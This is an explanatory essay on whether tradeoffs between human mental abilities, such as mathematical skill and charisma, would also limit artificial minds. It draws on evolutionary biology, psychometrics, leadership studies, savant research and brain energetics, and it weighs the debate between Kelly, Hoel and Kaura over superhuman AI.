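# Do the tradeoffs among human mental abilities apply to every possible mind?

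## What does it mean to say that minds must trade one ability for another?

Many people assume that a mind strong in one ability must be weak in another. A common example is the brilliant mathematician with no charm. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some writers use this assumption to conclude that no machine could far exceed people in many abilities at once. Others answer that any such tradeoff comes from the human brain and doesn't necessarily apply to other kinds of minds.

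The stereotype of the charmless mathematician contains three separate claims. The correlation claim is that people with more mathematical skill tend to have less charisma, meaning the ability to win other people's attention, trust and agreement. The competition claim is that if a particular person became better at mathematics, they would have to lose some charisma, because the brain cannot supply both. The necessity claim is that no possible mind, whatever its size, material or design, could improve at one without losing some of the other. A survey could settle the correlation claim, but testing the competition claim requires knowing how the brain produces these abilities. Data on humans alone could never establish the necessity claim, since all humans have the same kind of brain.

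Evolutionary biologists have long faced a version of this problem. *Trade-offs (and constraints) in organismal biology*, by Garland, Downs and Ives, reserves the word "tradeoff" for cases where one trait "cannot" increase without a decrease in another, as distinct from cases where it merely does not. On their account, a tradeoff can cause a negative correlation, but the correlation is not itself the tradeoff. Such a correlation can also arise without a tradeoff. *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters*, a study of water fleas, gives the example of oak trees, in which growth and reproduction correlated negatively because the climate acted on both at once, not because the trees were dividing a fixed supply of new tissue between them. Similarly, if a school sent its mathematical children to extra classes during the hours when the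 others made friends, those children could end up with weaker social skills even if the two abilities did not compete in the brain.

The choice of whom to compare can also produce a negative correlation between abilities. Garland (2014) recalls that some children in his school gym classes were athletic in general and others were not, so he saw no sign of a tradeoff between speed and stamina. But if we pool the top one percent of sprinters, marathon runners and decathletes, speed and stamina are negatively correlated, even if they were positively correlated in the population the athletes came from. This is a selection effect, a correlation that appears only because people were selected for the qualities being compared.

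Even if mathematics and charisma do compete inside the human brain, it would not follow that they must compete in every possible mind. Garland notes that speed and stamina trade off within certain families of lizards, partly because of the mix of fibre types in their muscles, but that the relation is weak across living lizards as a whole. Larger changes in body plan change the constraints on movement, as they did when birds and bats evolved from flightless ancestors and whales from land animals. A tradeoff that held for every human brain might likewise be specific to one family of minds.

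### Budgets and conflicts

A tradeoff is a relation in which a mind can raise one ability only by lowering another while everything else stays fixed. The frontier is the set of best combinations of abilities that a mind can reach under given constraints. A mind below its frontier can improve one ability without lowering the others, so it faces a tradeoff only at the frontier. Ecologists draw the same boundary for the traits of species. In *Different but equal*, a paper on ecological communities, physical and ecological constraints separate possible combinations of traits from impossible ones, and a species faces a tradeoff once it has evolved to the edge of what is possible.

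Suppose a mind has a fixed amount B of some resource, such as energy, brain tissue or hours of practice, and devotes x to mathematics and y to charisma, with x + y = B. Its skill at mathematics is √x and its charisma is √y, so each additional unit of the resource adds less than the one before.

| Budget B | Even split: maths, charisma | Everything on maths: maths, charisma |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1, 7.1 | 10, 0 |
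| 10,000 | 70.7, 70.7 | 100, 0 |

On the frontier, the squares of the maths and charisma scores add up to B, so the frontier is a quarter-circle of radius √B. On a curve of this shape, a pure specialist gives up a lot of the other ability for slightly more of its own. With a budget of 100, a specialist who let maths slip from 10 to 9.9 would free about two units, enough to raise charisma from 0 to 1.4. A larger budget pushes the whole curve outward. A generalist that splits 10,000 units evenly still faces a tradeoff, since a specialist with the same budget would be better at maths. But the generalist's maths score is about seven times that of the specialist with 100 units, and it has charisma as well. This is a budget tradeoff, which exists because two abilities draw on one limited resource, so a larger resource allows more of both.

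This result depends little on the square-root rule. If skill grew much more slowly, as log₁₀(1 + x) where x is the ability's share of the resource, the old specialist would score 2.0 in its specialty and the new generalist 3.7 in each ability. Under any rule where more resource always brings more skill, a generalist who splits the budget evenly overtakes the old specialist once the budget has more than doubled. With n abilities, the budget must grow more than n-fold, which could be a lot. The result can fail if skill stops rising at some level of resource, because a bigger budget can't raise skill past that point.

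In a different model, maths equals p and charisma equals 1 − p, where p is a single setting between 0 and 1. For example, p might be how literally a mind takes what it hears, which helps with proofs but can make conversation tiresome. The budget B does not appear in these equations, so at p = 0.5 both abilities equal 0.5 whether B is 100 or 10,000. This is a structural conflict, because the same setting helps one ability and harms the other, and a larger resource alone does not remove it. Garland and colleagues make the same distinction in biology, between what they call allocation constraints and functional conflicts. Garland's example of a functional conflict is the choice between gloves, which let the fingers work, and mittens, which keep them warm, a conflict that more wool does not remove.

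A material other than wool might avoid this tradeoff. A person who owns both can change from one to the other, though this takes time and chills the fingers. Similarly, a mind that could reset p between the study and the party would reach 1 in each ability, but not at the same time. People may also fall short of the best combinations that a structural conflict allows. An article on AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, argues that the processes that raise the intelligence of future systems can also raise their determination and courage. A reader commenting below it granted that no machine could have both maximal courage and maximal caution, but said a machine could probably still improve on humans in both. In the model, a person with 0.4 of each ability could reach 0.5 of each before improving one meant reducing the other.

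Budget tradeoffs can also be avoided when part of the budget is unused. An animal that forages only by day near the equator has about twelve hours for everything it does, as Garland and colleagues point out, but if it can meet its needs in far less time, it can forage for an extra hour without taking time from anything else. To establish a tradeoff between mathematics and charisma, one must therefore show that both use some finite resource of the brain and that the brain has none of it to spare.

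Competition can also hide from anyone who only compares people. Take three people with budgets of 50, 100 and 200 who each split evenly. Their scores are 5 and 5, 7.1 and 7.1, and 10 and 10: a perfect positive correlation, although each of them could become better at mathematics only by giving up charisma. Now take three people with the same budget of 100 who split it 80–20, 50–50 and 20–80. Their scores are 8.9 and 4.5, 7.1 and 7.1, and 4.5 and 8.9, and the correlation is negative. Biologists call this the Y-model, after the fork at which one supply divides into two. *Relative flux trade-offs and optimization of metabolic network functionalities*, a paper on cell metabolism, gives its formula, which in the notation used here is

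cov(x, y) = ½ [var(B) − var(x) − var(y)].

The two shares rise together across individuals when differences in budget outweigh differences in how people divide it, and move in opposite directions when budgets are similar and people differ mainly in how they divide them. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* credits this result to van Noordwijk and de Jong. Differences in budget can therefore hide a tradeoff in nature. Fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them should show a tradeoff between making seeds and making wasps, but according to *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects*, researchers could see it only after controlling for each fig's resources.

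Speed and accuracy are a well-documented case of the same kind in human thinking. A person who is hurried through a test gives worse answers, yet faster people are usually also more accurate. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, use this as an example of a relation that reverses direction between the group and the individual. So a correlation between two abilities across people, whether positive or negative, does not settle whether there is a tradeoff between them within each person.

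### The dispute over artificial minds

In April 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay disputing the expectation that machines will surpass people in general intelligence and then take over. He relies partly on an engineer's maxim that he applies to everything "made or born": "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." In his view, a mind that tries to do everything is like a Swiss-army knife, adequate at many jobs and excellent at none, and he sees no evidence that thinking is exempt from such tradeoffs. He also suggests that humans may already be near the maximum possible intelligence.

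The neuroscientist Erik Hoel took up the argument in the same year and widened the maxim into a principle that improving a mind at one thing impairs it at something else. The blogger Kaura gave the fullest reply to both in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura reports that Hoel pictures the mind as a set of sliders, most of them linked so that raising one lowers others. More attention, for instance, might mean worse memory.

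Kaura grants the sceptics a good deal. No intelligence is infinite, its growth may not be exponential, a machine may never do specifically human-style thinking as efficiently as a human does, and nothing can be the best at everything. The disagreement is over what follows. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. (Conceptual.) The abilities at issue are those that help an agent predict and influence the actual world. A mind need not be good at every conceivable problem in order to surpass people at these.
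2. (Conceptual.) The maxim that nothing can optimize every dimension puts no height on the limit. It is compatible with a mind far above the human level in every ability at issue.
3. (Empirical.) The limits on human thinking come mainly from biology: from the material of the brain, and from an evolutionary history that rewarded reproduction in social groups and not large-scale problem-solving.
4. (Empirical.) Among most people mental abilities correlate positively, and some savants (people with one extraordinary skill, often alongside a disability) function well in general. Both facts would be hard to explain if the abilities conflicted by their nature.
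5. (Empirical.) Designers can relax the human tradeoffs in a machine. They can supply more material, leave out the bodily and social tasks on which a brain spends so much, and let the system switch between styles of thinking that in people get in each other's way.

Kaura concludes that we can't infer from what we know about organic brains where tradeoffs arise in artificial minds, and that they may arise at levels of ability far above ours.

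The argument depends on premises 1 and 2 more than their plainness suggests. The budget model proves premise 2 in a simple case, since multiplying the budget by a hundred left the tradeoff intact but still produced a generalist seven times better than a specialist with the original budget. If the human tradeoffs were structural conflicts, though, extra resources would not help, and the argument would have to rely on the switching in premise 5. Whether the human tradeoffs come from limited resources or structural conflicts is an empirical question, and premise 3 is one answer to it.

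Premise 4 is the weakest. The positive correlations may well be real, but they do not rule out competition between the abilities, because differences in people's overall budgets would produce the same correlations even if the abilities did compete. The correlations do count against the simple slider picture, in which people who are high on one ability should generally be low on others. In 2017, premise 5 was a forecast about systems that nobody had built.

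The essay contains two conclusions. The modest one is that human tradeoffs are poor evidence about the limits of other minds, and premises 1 to 3 are nearly enough to support it. Kaura also thinks there is enough room for improvement to build a mind to which humans would look like mice or ants. That conclusion requires premise 5. It also requires the frontier for artificial minds to be very far out, which no argument about human biology can establish. Kaura partly concedes this by acknowledging that artificial systems may have necessary tradeoffs of their own and that nobody knows where they lie.

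Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) address the case of the charmless mathematician in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They respond to the objection that charismatic politicians, executives and pop stars run the world, rather than nerds. They agree about who runs it, but reply that charisma "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys". Like engineering skill, it comes from processes in the brain, many of them unconscious. They argue that anyone trying to build a machine with whatever separates human brains from mouse brains is therefore trying to build both charisma and engineering skill.

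Yudkowsky and Soares's point that charisma comes from the brain is a good answer to people who think charm is beyond the reach of AI research. It shows that a designed mind might have charisma, but not whether that mind would have to give up some mathematical ability to get it. Two abilities produced by the same organ might compete for its limited resources, whereas an ability produced by the kidneys would draw on separate ones.

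### What "intelligence" means here

The writers define intelligence differently. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the property that separates humans from mice, and explicitly not the one that separates nerds from jocks. Kaura means skill at predicting and influencing the world more powerfully than humans can collectively. Kelly denies that intelligence is a single quantity. He gives the example of a squirrel, which can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. No human could do that, yet squirrels are otherwise dim by our standards. He sees many kinds of thinking in different combinations, rather than one scale that places squirrels below humans, and he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

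The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) have since developed the many-dimensional view in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are an enormous number of kinds of goals and environments, and no single correct way to list and weight them. Any single score is therefore somewhat arbitrary, because if one model puts a system's intelligence at 3.56, another equally plausible model will give a very different number.

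Definitions based on goals have their own problem, which is that they can count power as intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that the most intelligent person in the world must then be Donald Trump, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. But a president achieves things with an office and a state as well as with a brain. This problem is manageable when studying tradeoffs, because we can compare what one mind could do that another could not, given the same position and means.

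"Smarter than humans" can be meaningful even if intelligence has many components. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball. The position takes running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting with power, and nobody could reduce these to one number without choosing weights arbitrarily. Yet every major-league centre fielder is far better at the position than the post's author, because he is far better at each component. A player who scores 9, 8 and 9 on three skills outranks one who scores 2, 3 and 1 under any positive weights. The weights can change the ranking only when each player is better at something. A commenter on the post objected, fairly, that we know the component skills of centre field but have no comparable list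 for intelligence. Superiority in every component of intelligence is therefore hard to verify, but the idea is still coherent.

Kelly's second argument is that no single machine will in fact do everything better than we do. After two centuries of industrial machinery, he notes, machines as a class are faster, stronger and better at cutting than we are, but no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some areas of strength for as long as human and artificial minds differ in their architecture. Both predictions could be right and still offer little comfort to anyone worried about machines. Humans do not beat squirrels at remembering acorns, yet *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, still describes a clear qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees. Kaura gives the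 example of the tardigrade, a microscopic animal that may survive extinction events that people would not. People can still clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, while tardigrades have no way to clear an area of people.

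## Are people who are good at mathematics worse at winning others over?

The claim that better mathematicians tend to have less charisma is the easiest part of the stereotype to check, and most of the evidence suggests the opposite. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest. Later researchers found the same pattern in tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory, reasoning and rotating shapes in the mind. Two such tests typically correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and negative correlations are rare.

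Psychologists summarise these correlations with the general factor, or g, which usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences among people on a broad set of tests. One person's abilities can therefore still differ widely. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, people two standard deviations above average in one (roughly the top 2 percent) will on average be one standard deviation above average in the other (roughly the top 16 percent). The name "general" can also mislead, because g describes how human abilities correlate and doesn't show that humans are intelligent across all domains, as the online essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out.

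The correlations also don't settle whether abilities compete inside one brain, because differences in people's total budgets can hide the competition. If maths and verbal skill split a fixed budget within each person, but the variance in people's total budgets is three times the variance in the difference between their two shares, the two skills will still correlate at 0.5. Health, schooling and genes that affect the whole brain could all make these totals vary.

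Abilities might also correlate because they help each other rather than compete. In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that a general factor would appear without any shared cause if each ability helped the others to grow during childhood. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from a science book. Kaura similarly writes in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that areas of cognition often "lean on and facilitate each other".

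### Maths tilt

Researchers can look past a shared cause by subtracting a person's verbal score from their maths score. They call the difference ability tilt. In 2014 the psychologist Thomas Coyle and colleagues reported that American students whose college-entrance scores tilted toward maths also tended to do better on other maths tests and worse on other verbal tests, and more often chose degrees in science and engineering. Coyle attributes this to students putting time and effort into one ability rather than the other.

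Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic, though. If a person's maths score is g + m and their verbal score is g + v, where g is the part the scores share and m and v are specific to each skill and vary independently, then g cancels and tilt is m − v. People with a high tilt will tend to have a high m and a low v, so tilt will correlate negatively with any other test that depends on v, even though m and v don't compete. Subtracting a person's average score from each of their scores also produces negative correlations. If someone takes ten tests, the ten differences must add up to zero, and this alone makes them correlate at about −0.11 on average when the tests are equally variable.

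A better test would estimate g from a separate set of tasks and then check whether m and v are still negatively correlated. An even better one would follow the same students for years and check whether those who pull ahead in maths end up with weaker verbal skills than they would otherwise have had. Tilt helps predict which careers people choose, but a student who tilts toward maths can have excellent maths and verbal skills.

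### Charisma and intelligence

Charisma depends on skill with emotions as well as verbal skill. Psychologists can measure emotional skill with problems that have better and worse answers, such as naming the feeling in a photographed face or choosing how to calm an angry colleague. MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, analysed scores from about 700 college students who took a test of this kind alongside conventional tests of mental ability. They concluded that emotional intelligence belongs one level below g in the hierarchy of mental abilities, like visual processing and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with different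 tests and 830 people.

People who reason well also tend to do well on emotional problems, though the relation is modest. The correlation is weakest for recognising expressions and strongest, at around 0.4, for understanding how emotions arise and change. A person can also know what would cheer up a room full of people without being able to do it.

In two studies of 417 people in total, the psychologist William von Hippel and colleagues asked participants' friends to rate how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were. The participants also took intelligence and personality tests, and answered 30 easy general-knowledge questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*, friends rated the faster thinkers as more charismatic, even after accounting for IQ and personality. Von Hippel had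 expected IQ to matter more than speed, but speed mattered more. However, speed did not predict other social skills, such as handling conflict or interpreting feelings. "People skills" may therefore be several abilities, and a mathematician could lack some of them and still be charming.

A larger study measured people's charismatic behaviour rather than their friends' opinions of them. In *Charisma is a costly signal*, Akstinaite, Jensen and colleagues (2024) scored people on charisma signalling, which they say takes creativity, symbolic language, expertise and consistent values. In a laboratory experiment with 1,998 members of the public, each additional standard deviation of intelligence was associated with 7.9 percent more signalling. The increase was 11 percent among 134 leaders in public services, and between 5.7 and 12.2 percent across three estimates for 41 US presidents. Scores on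 personality questionnaires did not correlate with signalling in the first two groups.

These positive relations are between general intelligence and charisma, not mathematical ability and charisma. Mathematical ability and charisma could still conflict among people of equal general intelligence, as m and v might. But someone who predicts that the cleverest people will be the worst at winning others over has to explain why cleverer people in these samples showed more of the behaviour that wins others over.

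### The manager who is too clever

One well-known result supports such a tradeoff. An earlier meta-analysis had found a correlation of 0.17 between leaders' intelligence and how effective others judged them to be. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, suspected that the relationship was curved, which a straight-line estimate would miss. They collected ratings of 379 mid-level managers from 2,905 people, mostly subordinates but also some peers and bosses. They had complete data for 171 of the managers, including scores on a 12-minute intelligence test, which averaged the equivalent of an IQ of about 111. The ratings included how much a manager inspired people and served as a model for them, which is close to charisma.

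Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. In standardised units, the slope was 0.55 at an IQ of 106 and −0.37 at 128. (The paper also gives −0.61 for the second slope, but −0.37 fits its other figures.) The curve appeared in eight of the ten styles of good leadership that the researchers measured.

Their explanation comes from a theory that Simonton published in 1985, and it concerns the audience more than the leader's brain. The theory assumes that people can follow someone up to one standard deviation cleverer than themselves, and no further. It also assumes that anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential critic. A leader's influence then depends on the share of the group just below him, who can follow, minus the share above him, who can criticise. For a group with normally distributed intelligence, the shares work out like this:

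| Leader's distance above the group average | Can follow | Can criticise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4% |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1% |
| 2 standard deviations | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3% |

The theory puts the best IQ for a manager about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. The managers' subordinates probably had an average IQ of about 106, so the theory predicted a peak at 124, close to the 120 that the researchers found. The peak is higher when the group is more intelligent. On this account, a manager past the peak has not given up social skill in exchange for intelligence, and might do very well with a different group.

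The theory also assumes that clever leaders do not simplify what they say, because simplifying might seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if a leader could simplify a message so that everyone both understood and accepted it, comprehension would stop mattering. Their model would then become equivalent to an earlier one, in which extra intelligence adds less and less influence but never reduces it. So the penalty also depends on leaders being unable to pitch one message to many minds at once, and people presumably vary in how well they can do this.

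The evidence for the fall is also weaker than the evidence for the rise. The researchers fitted a parabola, which is symmetrical about its peak, so even a manager with an IQ of about 129 would get the same predicted ratings as one with the sample's average of 111. Scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which would put only about ten of the 171 managers above 129. With so few people at the top, the estimate relies heavily on the assumption that the curve is a parabola, and it would be hard to tell a real decline from a levelling-off.

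The very clever managers scored lower on good styles of leadership, but they did not make more use of harmful styles, such as leaving their staff without direction. The Psychologist noted that the researchers had expected them to. The University of Lausanne, where Antonakis works, stressed that the study concerned perceptions and not objective performance. Antonakis expected very clever leaders to have less difficulty in strategic roles that depend less on personal relations. Simonton had earlier found a similar split among US presidents. The more brilliant presidents performed better in office, but the brightest won their elections by the narrowest margins.

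Antonakis also worked on the study of charisma signalling, and the two results are compatible. Clever people may produce more of the signals, while some audiences still respond less warmly when the speaker is too much more intelligent than they are. Nobody seems to have measured both effects in the same people, which would be the obvious next study.

### Empathizing and systemizing

Simon Baron-Cohen, an autism researcher at Cambridge, and his colleagues have made the best-known case for a tradeoff like the one in the stereotype. They distinguish empathizing, the drive to identify other people's thoughts and feelings and respond to them, from systemizing, the drive to analyse or build things that follow rules, such as machines, timetables or equations. In 2005 Nigel Goldenfeld, Baron-Cohen and Sally Wheelwright compared questionnaire scores for the two drives. On average, men scored higher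 on systemizing and women scored higher on empathizing, but their combined scores were about the same. The researchers suggested that the two drives might compete for resources in the brain.

The group has also proposed that testosterone before birth strengthens systemizing and weakens empathizing. If that is right, the human version of this tradeoff would be at least partly a structural conflict, because prenatal testosterone would affect both traits in opposite directions.

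In 2018 David Greenberg, Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on more than 600,000 people using short online questionnaires, a sample large enough to leave little doubt about the averages. They found the same average differences between the sexes, and autistic people of both sexes leaned further toward systemizing than other people.

Equal sums leave doubt about whether empathizing and systemizing compete, since each group may simply be ahead by a similar amount on one of the scales. The correlation across individuals is more direct evidence. In a study of nearly 1,800 Cambridge students by the same research group, it was only about −0.1, so either score accounted for roughly 1 percent of the variation in the other. Sex differences alone could produce a correlation of about that size. Suppose women score 0.6 standard deviations above men on empathizing, men score 0.6 above women on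 systemizing, and the two scores are unrelated within each sex. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, the correlation will be −0.08.

The more basic objection is that the questionnaires do not measure ability. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they find machines fascinating or can easily tell what someone else wants to talk about. Their answers reflect interests and self-image as well as skill, so someone who finds parties dull might still be good at socializing. When Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld combined the available studies in 2019, they found that people's ratings of their own ability to read others accounted for only about 1 percent of the variance in their scores on tests of that ability.

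In 2016 Teresa Escovar and colleagues tested the mathematics of 112 children directly, but used questionnaires to measure their empathizing and systemizing. Systemizing had no relation to mathematical achievement, which counts against the theory. But the more empathic children were worse at calculation, which is evidence for some sort of tradeoff. The children's social abilities seemed to explain the link. The study was small, and its result could reflect a limit in the brain or, say, sociable children paying more attention to their friends than to arithmetic. Still, the stereotype predicts this kind of result, and a larger study that tested both abilities directly would be more informative than another huge questionnaire survey.

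### Savants

Hoel offers savants as evidence for his view that mental abilities are like linked sliders, where raising one lowers others. A boy who can name the day of the week for any date in history but cannot dress himself does look as if his brain has put all its resources into one ability.

Kaura answers that these imbalances appear only at the extremes, and that some savants, whether from birth or after an injury, have no notable deficit. Daniel Tammet, an autistic British writer, recited 22,514 digits of pi from memory in 2004. He has since published several well-written books, so his memory for numbers does not seem to have left him weak in language.

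Clinical research supports parts of both positions. Darold Treffert, a psychiatrist who studied savants for decades, estimated that about one in ten autistic people has some savant skill, and that such skills are much rarer among people with other intellectual disabilities. These skills are mostly in music, art, calendar calculation, arithmetic, and mechanical or spatial work. Many savants have low IQs, but some score above the population average.

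In 2009 Patricia Howlin and colleagues reported on 137 autistic people, more than a quarter of whom had an outstanding skill or a marked peak on one part of an intelligence test. Nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 had a savant skill. This is evidence against the idea that savants gain their skills by losing general ability, since that idea predicts the greatest skills in people who have lost the most. Severe disability seems to hinder extraordinary skills, as it does ordinary ones.

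The definition of a savant also includes the contrast that Hoel wants to explain. Clinicians use the term for people whose skill stands out against a disability. People with the same skill and no disability aren't called savants. Arthur Benjamin, an American mathematics professor, mentally squares large numbers for paying audiences, but statistics on savants don't include him. Counting only people who have both a gift and a disability cannot show that gifts cause disabilities.

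None of this proves that savants gain their skills without losing other abilities. A savant who functions well might still have lost a little of some ability that nobody tested. In rare cases, patients begin to paint or compose after a brain injury or during dementia, and the loss may well have caused the gain, perhaps because one brain network had been suppressing another. Kaura compares such cases to a random shove that happens to land someone on a higher hill, but most strokes and other brain injuries leave people less able.

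### How the stereotype could arise anyway

Even if the correlation across people is positive or close to zero, many people think they have met the charmless mathematician. One possible reason is that the mathematicians they met were a selected group. For example, half of a group of 100 people might be strong at maths and half might be charming, with no relation between the two, and a profession might admit anyone who has at least one of these qualities.

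| | Charming | Not charming |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at maths | 25, admitted | 25, admitted |
| Weak at maths | 25, admitted | 25, rejected |

Among the 75 people admitted, 50 percent of the strong mathematicians are charming, compared with 100 percent of the weak ones. The correlation between mathematical ability and charm is −0.5 within the profession, although it is zero in the whole population and being good at maths has not made anyone less charming.

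The filter can even reverse a positive relation. Suppose that of 100 people, 35 are both strong at mathematics and charming, 35 are neither, 15 are only strong at mathematics, and 15 are only charming. The correlation between the two qualities is 0.4. The profession admits the 65 people who have at least one of them. Among those admitted, 70 percent of the strong mathematicians are charming, while all the weak ones still are, so the correlation is −0.3. Someone who had spent a whole career in this profession would have good evidence for the stereotype, even though it is false of people in general.

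Career choices can have a similar effect. In 2013 Ming-Te Wang, Jacquelynne Eccles and Sarah Kenny reported that, in a sample of college-bound American students, those strong in both maths and verbal skill were less likely to go into science and engineering than those strong in maths but only moderate in verbal skill. The students with both strengths had more options, and some chose other careers. If charm works the same way, many charming people with a gift for mathematics are now lawyers or executives, and their colleagues don't think of them as mathematicians.

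People who are exceptional at one thing also tend to be less exceptional at others, even when the abilities are positively correlated. Suppose mathematical ability and charisma correlate at 0.2. Someone three standard deviations above average in mathematics, about one person in 740, would on average be 0.6 standard deviations above average in charisma, or roughly in the top 27 percent. An observer who compares the two abilities in that person will notice the gap, and the charisma will look like a weakness even though it is above average.

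Practice is another possible source of the stereotype, and in this case the tradeoff is real. A teenager who works on competition problems for 20 hours a week over six years spends more than 6,000 hours on them, and some of those hours would otherwise have gone to friends, a debating club or a job in a shop. If charm improves with practice, the teenager ends up less charming than he or she could have been. This budget tradeoff comes from limited time, and it would exist even if the brain had room for both skills. Someone who learned mathematics twice as fast could reach the same standard and have 3,000 hours left for other people.

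## What makes abilities compete inside a human brain?

A teenager has limited hours to divide between maths practice and time with friends. The brain's own resources are also scarce, including energy, space inside the skull and attention. Mathematical ability and charisma might compete for one of these, or there might be a structural conflict between them.

### Energy

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a typical laptop charger supplies. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of the calories a resting person burns. In newborns, the share of calories is 65 percent.

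Much of this energy goes on sending signals. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, down a thin fibre called an axon, which ends at synapses, its junctions with other neurons. After each spike, the neuron has to pump charged atoms back across its membrane. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), Levy and Calvert estimated that computation in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, takes about 0.1 watts, and long-distance communication about 3.5 watts. The ratio of 35 depends on what counts as computation, and an earlier version of their work, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), gave a ratio of a little over 20.

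Spikes use so much energy that perhaps only 1 percent of the cortex's neurons can be very active at once. Two demanding activities that use different neurons may therefore compete for energy when done at the same time. But an hour of algebra doesn't use up the energy a person needs to socialize at dinner. A review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's laboratory found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5 percent more energy than a brain at rest (described in Quanta Magazine, 2025).

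Energy has probably forced more of a tradeoff between brain and body than between mental abilities. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may spend up to eight hours a day finding food. Humans have 86 billion neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel told Scientific American that our ancestors could support the extra neurons because cooking let them get more calories from the same food. If she is right, the tradeoff came from a limited energy supply, and our ancestors escaped it by increasing that supply.

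A machine's owner can give it more energy by buying more electricity. But moving information takes a lot of energy in machines, as it does in the brain. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a paper on neural networks, gives an example in which fetching two numbers from memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

### Space and wiring

An adult human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres. Anthropologists have long suspected that birth limits its size. A baby's head is about 9.5 centimetres wide at term, and the narrowest part of the mother's pelvis is typically only a little wider. The pelvis limits the newborn's brain more directly than the adult's, because human brains do most of their growing after birth. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's energy supply, rather than her pelvis, determines when pregnancy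 ends. Neither limit applies to a machine, which can be housed in a bigger room if it needs more space.

Two abilities would compete for limited space in the brain if learning one took tissue from the other. London taxi drivers provide some evidence that this happens. To qualify, they must memorise the layout of about 25,000 streets. In 2011 Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire reported on trainees whom they had tested before and after several years of study. Those who qualified gained grey matter at the back of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. They also did worse than a comparison group at recalling complex visual information. This is fairly direct evidence of competition, but the two abilities are closely related and depend on the same small structure. Mathematics and charisma have less in common, and no similar study seems to have found that learning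 one makes people worse at the other.

A larger skull would create a new problem, because wiring grows faster than the number of neurons. If each neuron connects to a fixed fraction of the others, doubling the neurons quadruples the connections. Wiring already takes up much of the brain. *Role of noise in neurons* (2007) reports up to 4 kilometres of axon in a cubic millimetre of cortex, and white matter, the tissue that carries long-distance connections, makes up about half of the human brain according to *Making BREAD*, a paper on brain-inspired AI.

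Large brains limit their wiring by connecting a smaller fraction of their neurons. They group neurons with similar functions into densely wired areas and have few long links between areas. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues in Scientific American that this division into areas is a solution to the wiring problem, not a sign of a cleverer brain. Adding enough long links to keep everything well connected would be self-defeating at some point, because the bundle of axons between the brain's two halves would become so thick that it pushed them apart, and signals would have further to travel.

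"If you want to improve one thing, you screw up something else," the neuroscientist Jan Karbowski says in the same article. He had argued in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* that larger brains probably give up some computing power to save space and energy. Unlike Hoel's linked sliders, Karbowski's tradeoffs are between properties of the brain's wiring, such as its volume and the delays along it. Good wiring can help many abilities at once. In one study of 29 people, those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas also had the best working memory, the ability to hold several items in mind. Such wiring might help a mathematician with both mathematics and conversation.

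Computer designers face a similar wiring problem when they connect thousands of chips. The brain has an advantage because it packs its wiring in three dimensions, while most chips are nearly flat. But a machine can use much longer wires because its signals travel much faster.

### Speed and noise

*Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* notes that in thin axons, signal speed grows with the square root of the axon's diameter. To double the speed, an axon has to be four times as wide, which takes four times the energy and gives it 16 times the cross-section. A fatty insulation called myelin speeds signals up, and the fastest human nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres a second.

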